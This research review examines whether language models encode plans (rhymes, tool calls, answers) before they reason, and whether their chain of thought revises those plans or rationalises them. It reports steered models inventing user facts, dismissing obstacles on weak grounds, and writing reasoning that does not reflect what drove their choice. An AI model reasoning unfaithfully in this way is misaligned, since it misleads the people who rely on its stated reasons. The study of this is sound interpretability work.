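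Maar and colleagues have separate evidence that models prepare for the rhyme. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the remaining text gave no sign that a rhyme was needed. When the second lines had been written after steering towards a new sound, the models completed them with that sound at similar rates. This looks like backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed to find in couplets. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering during their test. Both pointed strongly to the rhyme, so the model may have had little need for clues from the second line.

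The model may also start preparing a rhyme late in the second line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced word choice only near the end of the second line. A model that starts preparing a rhyme three words before it needs one is planning in a modest sense, but it could do this without having chosen anything at the line break.

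In most of these models, the plan seems to specify a sound rather than a particular word. When the researchers tried to steer towards *night* instead of *light*, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. If a model has planned only to rhyme with *grab it*, choosing *habit* over *rabbit* carries out the plan. To revise the plan through reasoning, the model would have to abandon the rhyme.

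Maar and colleagues also steered models at the question mark of simple questions, from an answer like *elephant* towards one like *whale*. All 23 models then wrote *an* less often and *a* more often before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen had found that small models often got the article wrong, but the results are compatible. Maar and colleagues chose easy questions with strongly suggested answers, preceded them with examples that used both articles, and strengthened the plan by steering. A weak plan can affect the article with this help and still fail when the model has to choose the article without it.

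### Whether later layers correct an early choice

Jacopin (2026) argues in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, higher layers don't cancel a choice made in lower layers while the model processes a single token, although in principle they could. He uses *prolepsis* to mean that early layers commit to an outcome and attention carries it to the output without correction, even if it is wrong.

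Jacopin tested correction directly on one prompt, a verse with its final word missing. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme with *about* and added a feature for *around*, starting at layer 22 of 26. The model then gave *around* a probability of 46%. Next, in the layers above, he added a feature for *back* at up to twice the strength. The probability of *around* rose slightly, to 51%, while *back* stayed close to zero.

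This is weak evidence that a commitment can't be reversed. The push towards *around* continued through the same layers as the push towards *back*, so the correction had to counteract an intervention that was still being applied. Jacopin also reports that an attention head in layer 21 didn't respond to the correction, but a correction added at layer 23 couldn't have affected an earlier layer. Another of his results is evidence that commitments can be reversed. Gemma normally rhymed two of ten test couplets, but rhymed eight when he skipped its last two layers, which suggests that those layers had been overriding rhymes.

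Jacopin's second task was factual recall in Llama. He replaced the model's internal state at the words naming a subject with the state for a different subject. This changed 22.5% of answers in the lowest four layers and none in the top four. He takes this to mean that the decision had become irrevocable, but the final token's state may already have contained the information it needed about the subject. He acknowledges that resistance to correction could be a general property of the residual stream, in which later layers tend to refine what earlier ones have added.

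Jacopin's choice of rhyme hardly counts as a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the rhyming word comes next. In a revised version of the paper, he notes that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models, unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment also doesn't test reasoning, which would take place over many later tokens and could bring in considerations that were absent when the model made its choice.

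### How far ahead the plans reach

Chains of thought are much longer than couplets, so they offer more room for a distant plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from each point in a model's reasoning, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. They used 12 kinds of task and two main models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to reason more directly.

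The paper's clearest result comes from a task called Parity, in which the model decides whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer before it starts to write. But the probes performed at chance almost to the end. In the specially trained model, they were right 51% of the time after it had counted the second-last digit and 97% after the last. It seems that the model reached the answer through its reasoning and had no earlier answer to revise.

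On easier questions that tested common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard this as a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan, because the early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. A rough impression could still influence the final answer, but a probe can't show whether it does.

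Except on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, probes on the specially trained model could not predict far ahead. The actual token was among a probe's five best guesses more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Probes could also predict the length of the reasoning for Parity, but that length depends on the length of the sequence in the prompt. Their length predictions were much less reliable on a task that required finding a path through a network, where the prompt contained no such clue.

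Xu and colleagues relied entirely on probes, so they would have missed any plan stored in a form their probes couldn't read. The rhyme experiments don't settle how far current frontier models plan either, because they used much smaller or older models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, since it supplies the correct next word even after the model has prepared badly. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may encourage more planning in reasoning models.

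A plan that lasts two tokens, like the one for *an accountant*, is too brief for reasoning to revise. Even a typical second line, at about eight tokens, leaves room for barely one sentence of reconsideration, which would have to go in the middle of the poem. Models usually reason before they answer, so a rhyme planned at a line break in the answer doesn't exist until the reasoning is over. Reasoning can revise such a plan only if something interrupts the model after the plan forms and before the model writes the rhyme. Answers and tool calls that a probe can read before the reasoning begins would leave much more time for revision, if they turn out to cause what the model later does.

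## How can correcting a plan be told apart from correcting the text?

When a model reconsiders an answer, it may be responding to a plan in its activations or to words it has already written. Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people, who often break off in the middle of a word and replace it, either because they heard the mistake or because they caught it before they had finished saying it. Experimenters can help separate these explanations by playing loud noise, which stops speakers from hearing themselves but doesn't affect their plans. A language model's plan is harder to isolate because it depends on the preceding text.

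### Catching a word before saying it

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. One said, in translation, "to the ye.., to the orange node", stopping partway through *yellow*. Levelt proposed that speakers check both their inner speech and what they hear themselves say, interpreting each as they would another person's speech and comparing the result with what they meant. On this theory, speakers have access to their intention and to the finished wording, but little or none to the steps in between.

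Some speech repairs happen too quickly for speakers to have heard the mistake. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) cites estimates that hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds. But many interruptions come around 140 milliseconds after the error begins, and one speaker got only as far as the *v* of *vertical* before switching to *horizontal*. *Error monitoring in speech production* (Hartsuiker and Kolk, 2001) describes a computer simulation of Levelt's theory that could reproduce the timing of people's repairs. Without the inner check, which examines words before they are spoken, the simulation took much longer than people do to interrupt an error.

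The noise experiments test the inner check more directly, by counting the errors speakers still catch when they can't hear their own voices. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that in an experiment by Lackner and Tuller, speakers who formed a consonant in the wrong part of the mouth, such as *t* for *p*, caught 92% of these errors normally and 84% under noise. When the error was in whether the vocal cords vibrated, such as *b* for *p*, they caught 72% normally and 19% under noise.

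Gauvin, Mertens and colleagues (2017), in *Verbal monitoring in Parkinson's disease*, counted repairs in more natural speech. Their comparison group of 16 healthy people described a dot's path through a network of drawings, with noise at about 90 decibels half of the time. These speakers repaired 48% of their errors without noise and 30% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The repair rate for errors of meaning, such as saying *dishwasher* for *washing machine*, fell significantly, from 50% to 22%. People can therefore repair some errors without hearing them, though hearing themselves seems to help them notice a wrong word.

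Noise doesn't fully isolate the inner check, because speakers can still feel their lips and tongue. Nooteboom and Quené suggest in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* that this may be why, in their earlier experiments, noise didn't affect how often people detected errors of sound. In *Production and Detection of Speech Errors*, Postma and Noordanus (1996) asked people to report their own errors as they rushed through tongue twisters silently without moving their mouths, by mouthing the words, aloud under noise, or aloud with normal hearing. People reported about as many errors in silent speech as when mouthing or speaking under noise, and more when they could hear themselves.

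Nobody else can check an error in silent speech, but the body sometimes provides evidence of one. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe experiments that induced people to swap the first sounds of word pairs such as *tool kits*, where the swap produces a taboo phrase. People made fewer of these slips than harmless ones. Their skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, was stronger on the taboo pairs even when they said the words correctly. They seem to have formed the slip internally and stopped it before saying it.

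In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) changed what speakers heard without changing what they planned to say. Participants named the colours of printed words while listening to themselves through headphones. Occasionally, when a participant said "grey", the headphones played an earlier recording of the same person saying "green", or the reverse. When the timing was right to within 20 milliseconds, participants missed about two thirds of these swaps. In 85% of all the unnoticed swaps, they took the substituted word for their own. Some then corrected themselves with words such as "I mean grey", although they had planned and said *grey*, so they were correcting the sound in the headphones rather than a mistake in the plan.

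Catching a word early is also different from changing one's mind. The speaker who abandoned *yellow* presumably meant *orange* all along. In Levelt's collection, 399 repairs corrected an error and 290 made an accurate description clearer or more suitable. The speaker replaced one message with another in only 10, as in "We go straight on or... We come in via red". Those 10 are most like a model switching from *rabbit* to *habit* because its reasoning supports a different ending.

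### Why replaying a transcript rebuilds the plan

When a person reads a transcript of an old conversation, she doesn't automatically recover what she was about to say at each point. A language model does something close to this. In the models described earlier, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at position *i* and layer *l* are

hᵢˡ = fˡ(t₁, …, tᵢ)

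Here t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens so far, and the model's weights determine the function fˡ. Any plan at position *i* is part of these activations, so the same text always produces the same plan. The only random step is when the software picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

Suppose a researcher gives a fresh copy of the model the line about the carrot, up to the line break, along with everything else the first copy processed, including system instructions and any hidden reasoning. Although the fresh copy has only read the line, it computes the same activations as the copy that wrote it, apart from small rounding differences, and has the same plan for *rabbit*. Both copies will then correct the ending equally often, so comparing them can't show whether a model has special knowledge of its own plans.

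Running the model repeatedly doesn't vary the plan either. Suppose it continues from the line break 100 times, ending 60 lines with *rabbit* and 40 with *habit*. Its state at the line break is identical every time, and the endings differ because the software happens to pick different tokens afterwards. The 60 *rabbit* endings therefore don't show that the model planned *rabbit* 60 times. A model can have both candidates active at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in this couplet.

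Noise can keep speakers from hearing their own voices, but hiding a model's words from it may also hide its plan. If researchers block later tokens from attending to the line break, those tokens also lose access to whatever the model stored there. Without some intervention, the transcript can't show whether a model that correctly names its planned ending detected the plan or guessed it from the words.

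### Changing the plan or the text alone

Researchers can alter a model's activations while keeping the text fixed. For example, they can steer the model towards *rabbit* at the line break of a poem it would normally end differently, switch the steering off, and ask it to reconsider. They then compare its reasoning with that of an unsteered model given the same text. If both are equally likely to write that they had been leaning towards *rabbit*, the implanted state doesn't explain the claim. If the steered model writes it much more often, its reasoning depends on something that isn't in the text.

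The same comparison works for a plan the model formed itself. Researchers can remove *rabbit* from the activations at the line break and ask the model to reconsider its ending. If the model still writes that it is giving up *rabbit*, it is probably guessing the word from the first line. This version avoids a weakness of implanted plans, which may be unlike any the model forms naturally and so unusually easy or hard for it to detect.

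The opposite approach is to keep the plan and change the text. Later words can't alter earlier activations, so an experimenter can let the model plan *rabbit* at the line break and then insert "His hunger was a powerful" as a prefill. The plan is still in the cache, but the visible words now suit *habit*. If the model is asked what it intended and answers *habit*, it is probably relying on the text, much as Lind's participants relied on what they heard through their headphones. Changing a word before the line break takes more work, because the model recomputes everything after it and the experimenter has to copy the activations that carry the old plan back into place. Researchers have run prefill and matched-text controls on Llama-3.3-70B.

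An intervention can also change a model's behaviour just by disturbing it. A push towards *rabbit* might make the model hesitate or write more cautiously, but an equally strong push towards *Tuesday* might do the same. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, such as the one for *Tuesday*. A random direction is a weaker control because the model may hardly respond to it. If the unrelated push produces just as many corrections, the corrections aren't evidence that the model detected a plan for *rabbit*.

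If the experimenter steers the model toward a plan only once, later computation may gradually weaken the plan, so the model can abandon it without reconsidering it. Continuous steering prevents this, but it also keeps counteracting the model's reasoning. Running both versions shows how much the result depends on continued steering.

Researchers also need to know what the model would have done without reasoning, so in one version of the experiment it has to act immediately. But reasoning gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it acts. To separate this effect from the effect of what the reasoning says, researchers can replace the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, such as a passage about the history of bridges. The model might still do useful computation while processing the filler, but the filler contains no argument for changing the plan.

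### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers choose 100 simple questions that a model normally answers from memory. At the last token of each question, they steer the model once towards calling a search tool, without changing the question's text. The model uses the tool on 1 of the 100 questions without steering, and on 2 when steered with equal strength in an unrelated direction. When steered towards searching, it uses the tool on 96 if it has to act at once. The researchers count a plan as reversed when the model answers directly.

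They then vary what comes between the question and the action. All the inserted texts are about as long as the reasoning that the model writes for itself. These results, like all the numbers in this example, are invented:

| Steering | Text before the model acts | Plans reversed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | None | 4 |
| Once | Neutral filler | 19 |
| Once | Reasoning copied from an unsteered run | 48 |
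| Once | Reasoning copied from a run with an unrelated direction | 47 |
| Once | The model's own reasoning | 61 |
| Continuous | Neutral filler | 2 |
| Continuous | The model's own reasoning | 12 |

There were 61 reversals with the model's own reasoning, 19 with filler and 4 with no reasoning. The filler comparison is needed because, without it, a researcher would credit reasoning with all 57 additional reversals. Of those, 42 depend on what the reasoning contains. The other 15 also happen with filler and probably reflect the fading of the push, perhaps helped by computation that the model did while processing the filler.

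Some of those 42 don't require the model to detect its plan. An unsteered copy, which has no plan to search, might write that the capital of France is easy to remember and needs no search. When the researchers insert that passage after a steered question, the model can follow it as it would any other advice. Copied reasoning reverses 48 plans, 29 more than filler, so reading sensible text is enough to explain that part of the effect.

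The model's own reasoning reverses another 13. Only this difference bears on whether reasoning can revise a plan by responding to it, because only here did the model write its reasoning with the implanted plan present. Reasoning copied from the run with an unrelated direction does no better than reasoning from an unsteered run, so a general disturbance probably doesn't explain the difference. The steering might still have activated the idea of searching without the model detecting any plan to search. The researchers could test this with a direction that makes the model mention searching but doesn't make it search.

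The 13 reversals are also a net figure. The model may sometimes notice its plan to search and reject it, and at other times the plan may lead it to write a defence of searching. If the first effect adds 25 reversals and the second removes 12, the net figure is 13. If the two effects are equally strong, the net figure is zero, even though the model sometimes detects its plan. To find effects that cancel out, the researchers would need to read the reasoning and check which passages change the action.

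With 100 independent trials in each condition, the difference of 13 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 27, so it could be due to chance. The difference of 42 points between filler and the model's own reasoning is much too large to be due to chance. An experiment could therefore show that reasoning changes what the model does and still be too small to show that the reasoning responds to the plan. Four times as many questions would halve the margin of error.

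Under continuous steering, the model's own reasoning reverses only 12 plans, which is still 10 more than filler reverses.

Replaying the transcripts can help explain why 39 plans survived the model's own reasoning after a single push. The researchers give each question and its reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model, which computes its activations from the text alone and so lacks the implanted plan. Suppose the copy still searches in 30 cases. In those, the written reasoning is enough to produce a search, probably because it argues for one. In the other 9, the copy answers directly, so the reasoning alone would have led to a direct answer, and the original model searched because the plan was still in its cache.

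## When a decision is encoded before reasoning begins, does the reasoning change it?

A language model with outside tools must decide, for each request, whether to call one, and a reasoning model may write several hundred tokens before deciding. Two studies from 2026 found that probes could often predict a model's choice before it had written any reasoning. Both then steered models towards the opposite choice and concluded that reasoning often justifies a choice the model has already made.

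### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests paired with lists of tools. In their main dataset, When2Call, calling a tool is the right response to about 57% of the requests. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that no tool fits. A second dataset, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that match none of the available tools.

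The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, using nine points from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random request that ended in a tool call higher than a random one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and set.

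The probes did noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the dip may instead occur because each probe read only one token. The models usually began by restating the request, and a token in the middle of a restatement may carry little information about the decision, even if the decision is still in the cache a few tokens back. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar dip when models decided whether to refuse a request. In both studies, the dip is weak evidence that a model has reconsidered its decision.

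The decision the probes decoded before the reasoning began matched the one they decoded at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The decision decoded at the end almost always matched what the model did.

### How many revisions could 80% agreement hide?

Suppose the two readings agree on exactly 80 of 100 requests. The other 20 look like changes of mind, but some may be requests on which the early probe misread the decision. Let *r* be the share of decisions that the model revises and *e* the share of early decisions that the probe misreads, and suppose that misreadings are equally common whether or not the model revises. The readings disagree if the model revises a decision that the probe read correctly, or keeps one that the probe misread:

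0.20 = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

so r = (0.20 − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the model revises a decision that the probe had misread, the readings agree and the revision goes unnoticed. For different error rates, the formula gives these numbers, rounded to whole requests:

| Early decisions misread | Revisions among the 20 disagreements | Revisions hidden among the 80 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 16 | 1 |
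| 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 15% | 6 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

The results don't show which row is right. Esakkiraja and colleagues report AUROC, which can be converted into a rough accuracy. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, its accuracy is Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 then corresponds to about 82% accuracy, and 0.95 to about 88%. For their refusal probes, Ri and colleagues reported AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.95 and accuracies, averaged over the two outcomes, from 76% to 88%, which is almost exactly what the formula gives.

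But this accuracy measures how well the early probe predicts the model's final action. Every revision counts as an error by the probe, so the accuracy can't be used to choose a row of the table. The 80% agreement adds little, because the reading at the end is nearly the same thing as the action, and agreement with it therefore measures nearly the same thing as the early probe's accuracy. Nobody has an independent record of what the model had decided at the start.

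Even 20 isn't a strict upper limit. On some requests, a model might reliably start out planning to call a tool and then decide against it while reasoning. Since the researchers trained their probes on final actions, a probe could learn to recognise such requests and predict that the model won't call a tool. These revisions would then count as agreement between the probe's prediction and the final action.

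Base rates leave room for another possibility, which is that the model sometimes had no early decision at all. Two unrelated series of decisions that each favoured a tool 57% of the time would still agree in about 51% of cases, because 0.57² + 0.43² = 0.51. They would disagree in the other 49%. If the model were undecided on 41 of the 100 requests, and the early reading on those had nothing to do with the outcome, the result would again be 20 disagreements. The reasoning would have made 41 decisions and revised none. (The 57% is the share of requests that call for a tool, and the models' own share may have been different.)

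Forcing a model to act before it reasons gives a more direct measure. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of several models, including Qwen3-4B, after each sentence and made them answer. When Qwen3-4B had to pick one tool from a set, its choice stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end in 98% of cases. Picking a tool is different from deciding whether to use one, so the remaining 2% can't be used to estimate *r* for the earlier study. But the result does suggest that decisions of this kind rarely change, and that the lower rows of the table are more plausible than the top one.

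### Pushing the model towards the other action

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues turned it into a steering direction, which they applied while the model read the request and at every token it generated. For each model and set, they pushed 100 requests that normally led to a tool call away from it, and 100 that normally didn't towards one. At the strongest setting, the action changed this often:

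| Model and requests | Away from a tool, with reasoning | Away, without reasoning | Towards a tool, with reasoning | Towards, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

GLM-Z1-9B had no mode without reasoning. As a control, the researchers steered both models with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, judging statements true or false. This changed none of the actions, so the changes seen with the tool-call direction came from something specific to that direction.

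In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it could not play audio and told the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it again noted that the request was about playing music, not volume. This had led it to decline in the first run, but now it wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and did so.

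Steering usually lengthened the reasoning. When it made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the average reasoning grew from 420 tokens to 735. In every combination of model, dataset and steering direction, the requests where steering changed the action already had longer reasoning without steering than the requests where it didn't. These may have been closer decisions, which were easier to change, but steering also acted on more tokens when the reasoning was longer.

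Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and assigned the difference to one of six categories. They knew which response was steered and in which direction. They chose the same category for between 62% and 93% of responses, depending on the setting. Adding up all the cases in which they agreed and the action had changed gives these totals:

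| Main change in the steered response | Pushed towards a tool | Pushed away from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Mentioned an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged and re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the other action | 1 | 23 |

The sixth category, no meaningful difference, never applied when the action changed. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models often invent reasons to justify the imposed choice, especially when steered towards a tool. Invented or dismissed facts account for 156 of the 161 changes towards a tool call, but only 4 of the 88 changes away from one. One likely reason is that a tool call needs details. A model steered into a call that the request doesn't support has to fill them in, as with the volume of 100, whereas it can decline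 to make a call without inventing anything. For instance, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model, steered away from its search tool, reasoned at length about whether the tool also needed a state, then asked the user for more information.

### Answers encoded before "Let's think step by step"

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five smaller models that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about an ordering. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers probed the activations at that final colon. These are the AUROC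 scores of the best probes:

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The probes were much weaker on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning improved accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they reason. This fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, going from 65% to 90% correct, yet its early probe was the best of the five. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its early probe was the worst. Small models may answer these questions too erratically to predict.

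The researchers then took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. Both exceptions were on sports, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%. So the models mostly didn't need their written reasoning to reach the same answer. They may still not have had the answer before the reasoning, because a model can also work it out after the dots, while reading "So the best answer is:". On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer, although the early probe for that model was poor.

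Misleading reasoning had more effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 made small edits to the models' own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Depending on the model, this changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms but only 10% to 38% on social questions. The early probes were almost perfect on both tasks, so a high AUROC is a poor guide to how easily reasoning can change an answer. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as defeasible, meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them.

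*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports a larger effect in a model that makes navigation decisions. When the researchers randomly inverted the directions in the model's own reasoning, its score fell from about 72% to 17%. Written content can therefore override an encoded answer. But researchers supplied the misleading text, so the models could follow it without detecting the answer they had been about to give. When a model writes its own reasoning, it often includes nothing that counts against its early answer.

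Cox and colleagues also steered the models towards the wrong answer by adding the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random directions of the same size at right angles to it. The probe's direction always changed more answers than the random ones, and the gap was largest in the two biggest models. Random directions generally changed at most about half of the answers, about what guessing on a yes-or-no question would change.

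The researchers had predicted two kinds of fault in the resulting reasoning. In one, the model invents a premise and reasons correctly from it. Asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, a steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In the other, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

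Cox and colleagues take the invented premises as a sign that the models could still reason, because the falsehoods supported the imposed answer. But in a random sample of 200 classified responses, GPT-5-mini had labeled 108 as having both false premises and an invalid conclusion, 47 as having only false premises, 40 as having only an invalid conclusion, and five as sound. Responses with both faults made up a larger share as the steering grew stronger, so much of this reasoning was probably just damaged.

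### Is this rationalisation?

In both studies, the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so it could have affected the choice in two ways. It could have changed the choice directly, with the reasoning serving only to justify it. Or it could have made certain statements in the reasoning more likely, such as "the function is set_volume", and the model could then have acted on what it had written. In that case the reasoning would be a cause of the choice, even if it was bad reasoning. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model would help separate the two effects, but neither paper reports such a test.

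Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes rule out the second route, because the answer changed while the reasoning still supported the original one. The argument works for those cases, but they also note that they were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer. The steering may have favoured the word *implausible* then, without changing any earlier decision. They suggest stopping the steering just before the answer.

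Continuous steering also puts reasoning at a disadvantage, because even after the model wrote a good objection, the next token was biased as much as before. This also undermines the comparison between Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning. The model gave in more often when it reasoned, but reasoning also exposed it to steering for hundreds of additional tokens, so the difference may not mean that reasoning itself makes a model easier to sway.

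Steering only once would be fairer, and it seems feasible. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks, starting at the last token of the prompt and stopping shortly afterwards. Steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. On some tasks, this brief steering determined the format of the final answer, which the model gave after it had finished reasoning. But a model has no particular reason to argue against a format, so these results don't show whether steering once towards the wrong action would still work if the model reasoned against that action.

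The same problem makes it unclear whether these encoded decisions count as latent plans. Both research teams derived their steering directions from activations before the reasoning, and steering with those directions changed both the reasoning and the outcome. But because the teams steered at every generated token, they haven't shown that the state before the first reasoning token normally causes either. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered while the model processed the request, which could have changed how it interpreted the tools. Cox and colleagues leave open whether their steering edited an early commitment. Intervening only at the position just before the first reasoning token would settle the matter, as intervening at the line break did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

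### The cases that resisted

Many decisions did not change even under the strongest steering. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B kept its original action in 79 of 100 cases when steered towards calling a tool and in 89 of 100 when steered away from it. Llama-3.3-70B has also resisted steering in other experiments. The models may have detected and rejected an implanted decision while reasoning, or the steering may never have implanted one.

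When steering towards a tool call failed to change Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, the second explanation seems more likely. The reasoning averaged 156 tokens, compared with 158 without steering, and the judges saw no meaningful difference in 33 of the 35 cases on which they agreed. When steering away from a tool call failed, the reasoning more than doubled in length, from 208 tokens to 477. In one case, a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. The steered model's reasoning questioned whether the weather tool accepted states and raised the option of asking for a city. It then noted that the tool's example was a national park, and the model made the same call as it had without steering. The reasoning may have helped preserve the original decision in this case, but the early probe had put the probability of a tool call at 1.00, so the model might have made the call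 anyway.

In another case, a user asked for an application's name and version, which no tool could supply. The steered model first wrote that it needed to use a weather function. It then went through the available tools one by one, found none that fit, and declined to make a call. The model appears to have revised its decision successfully, but it had already written the idea down, so it could have corrected it by reading its own text.

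Steering had the least effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, and the effect was negligible on all four tasks. The model's early probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than the other models' probes on the remaining tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write and less on an early answer. If so, reinforcement learning may make early answers easier to revise. But the steering method may also have failed on this model. GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its components, and Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They could still predict its tool calls before it began to reason, and other researchers have decoded answers early in the reasoning of both GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1.

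### How answers move when nobody steers

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of a model's final answer after each step of ordinary reasoning. The multiple-choice questions covered everyday knowledge, graduate-level science and law-school admission test material. The final answer differed from the initial one in 25% of cases for models trained only to follow instructions and 24% for reasoning models. When reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the instruction-trained models to be correcting a mistake.

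A third group changed their answers in 65% of cases. These were distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. The probability of their final answer often jumped near the end of the reasoning, sometimes at the last step. But few of these changes revised a settled choice, because distilled models started out much less certain. On one set of five-option questions, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model was right 19% of the time without reasoning, which is no better than guessing, and 86% of the time with it.

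How often a model changes its answer while reasoning depends on the kind of question as well as the model. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept the same answer throughout its reasoning on 59% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 19% of mathematical problems with a numerical answer. In many of the changes, the model returned to its previous answer within three sentences. After excluding these, the researchers still found lasting changes on about three quarters of the mathematical problems.

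Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied when answers change in three reasoning models, using only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident of its answer. In most of these, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the largest single rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before that sentence, the model often held an answer different from its final one with fairly high confidence, and afterwards the answer hardly changed. The sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS-20B.

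These changes of answer are real and depend on the content of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning up to the turning point, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. These results don't show that the model detected its earlier answer, though, because a calculation that reaches 12 will replace an early guess of 15 whether or not the model has access to the guess.

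Decisions about safety seem to change less. Ri and colleagues compared how four reasoning models handled requests with reasoning on and off. The usual response, to refuse or to comply, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model respond several times from that point, the responses nearly always agreed, so any change the reasoning made had mostly happened by then.

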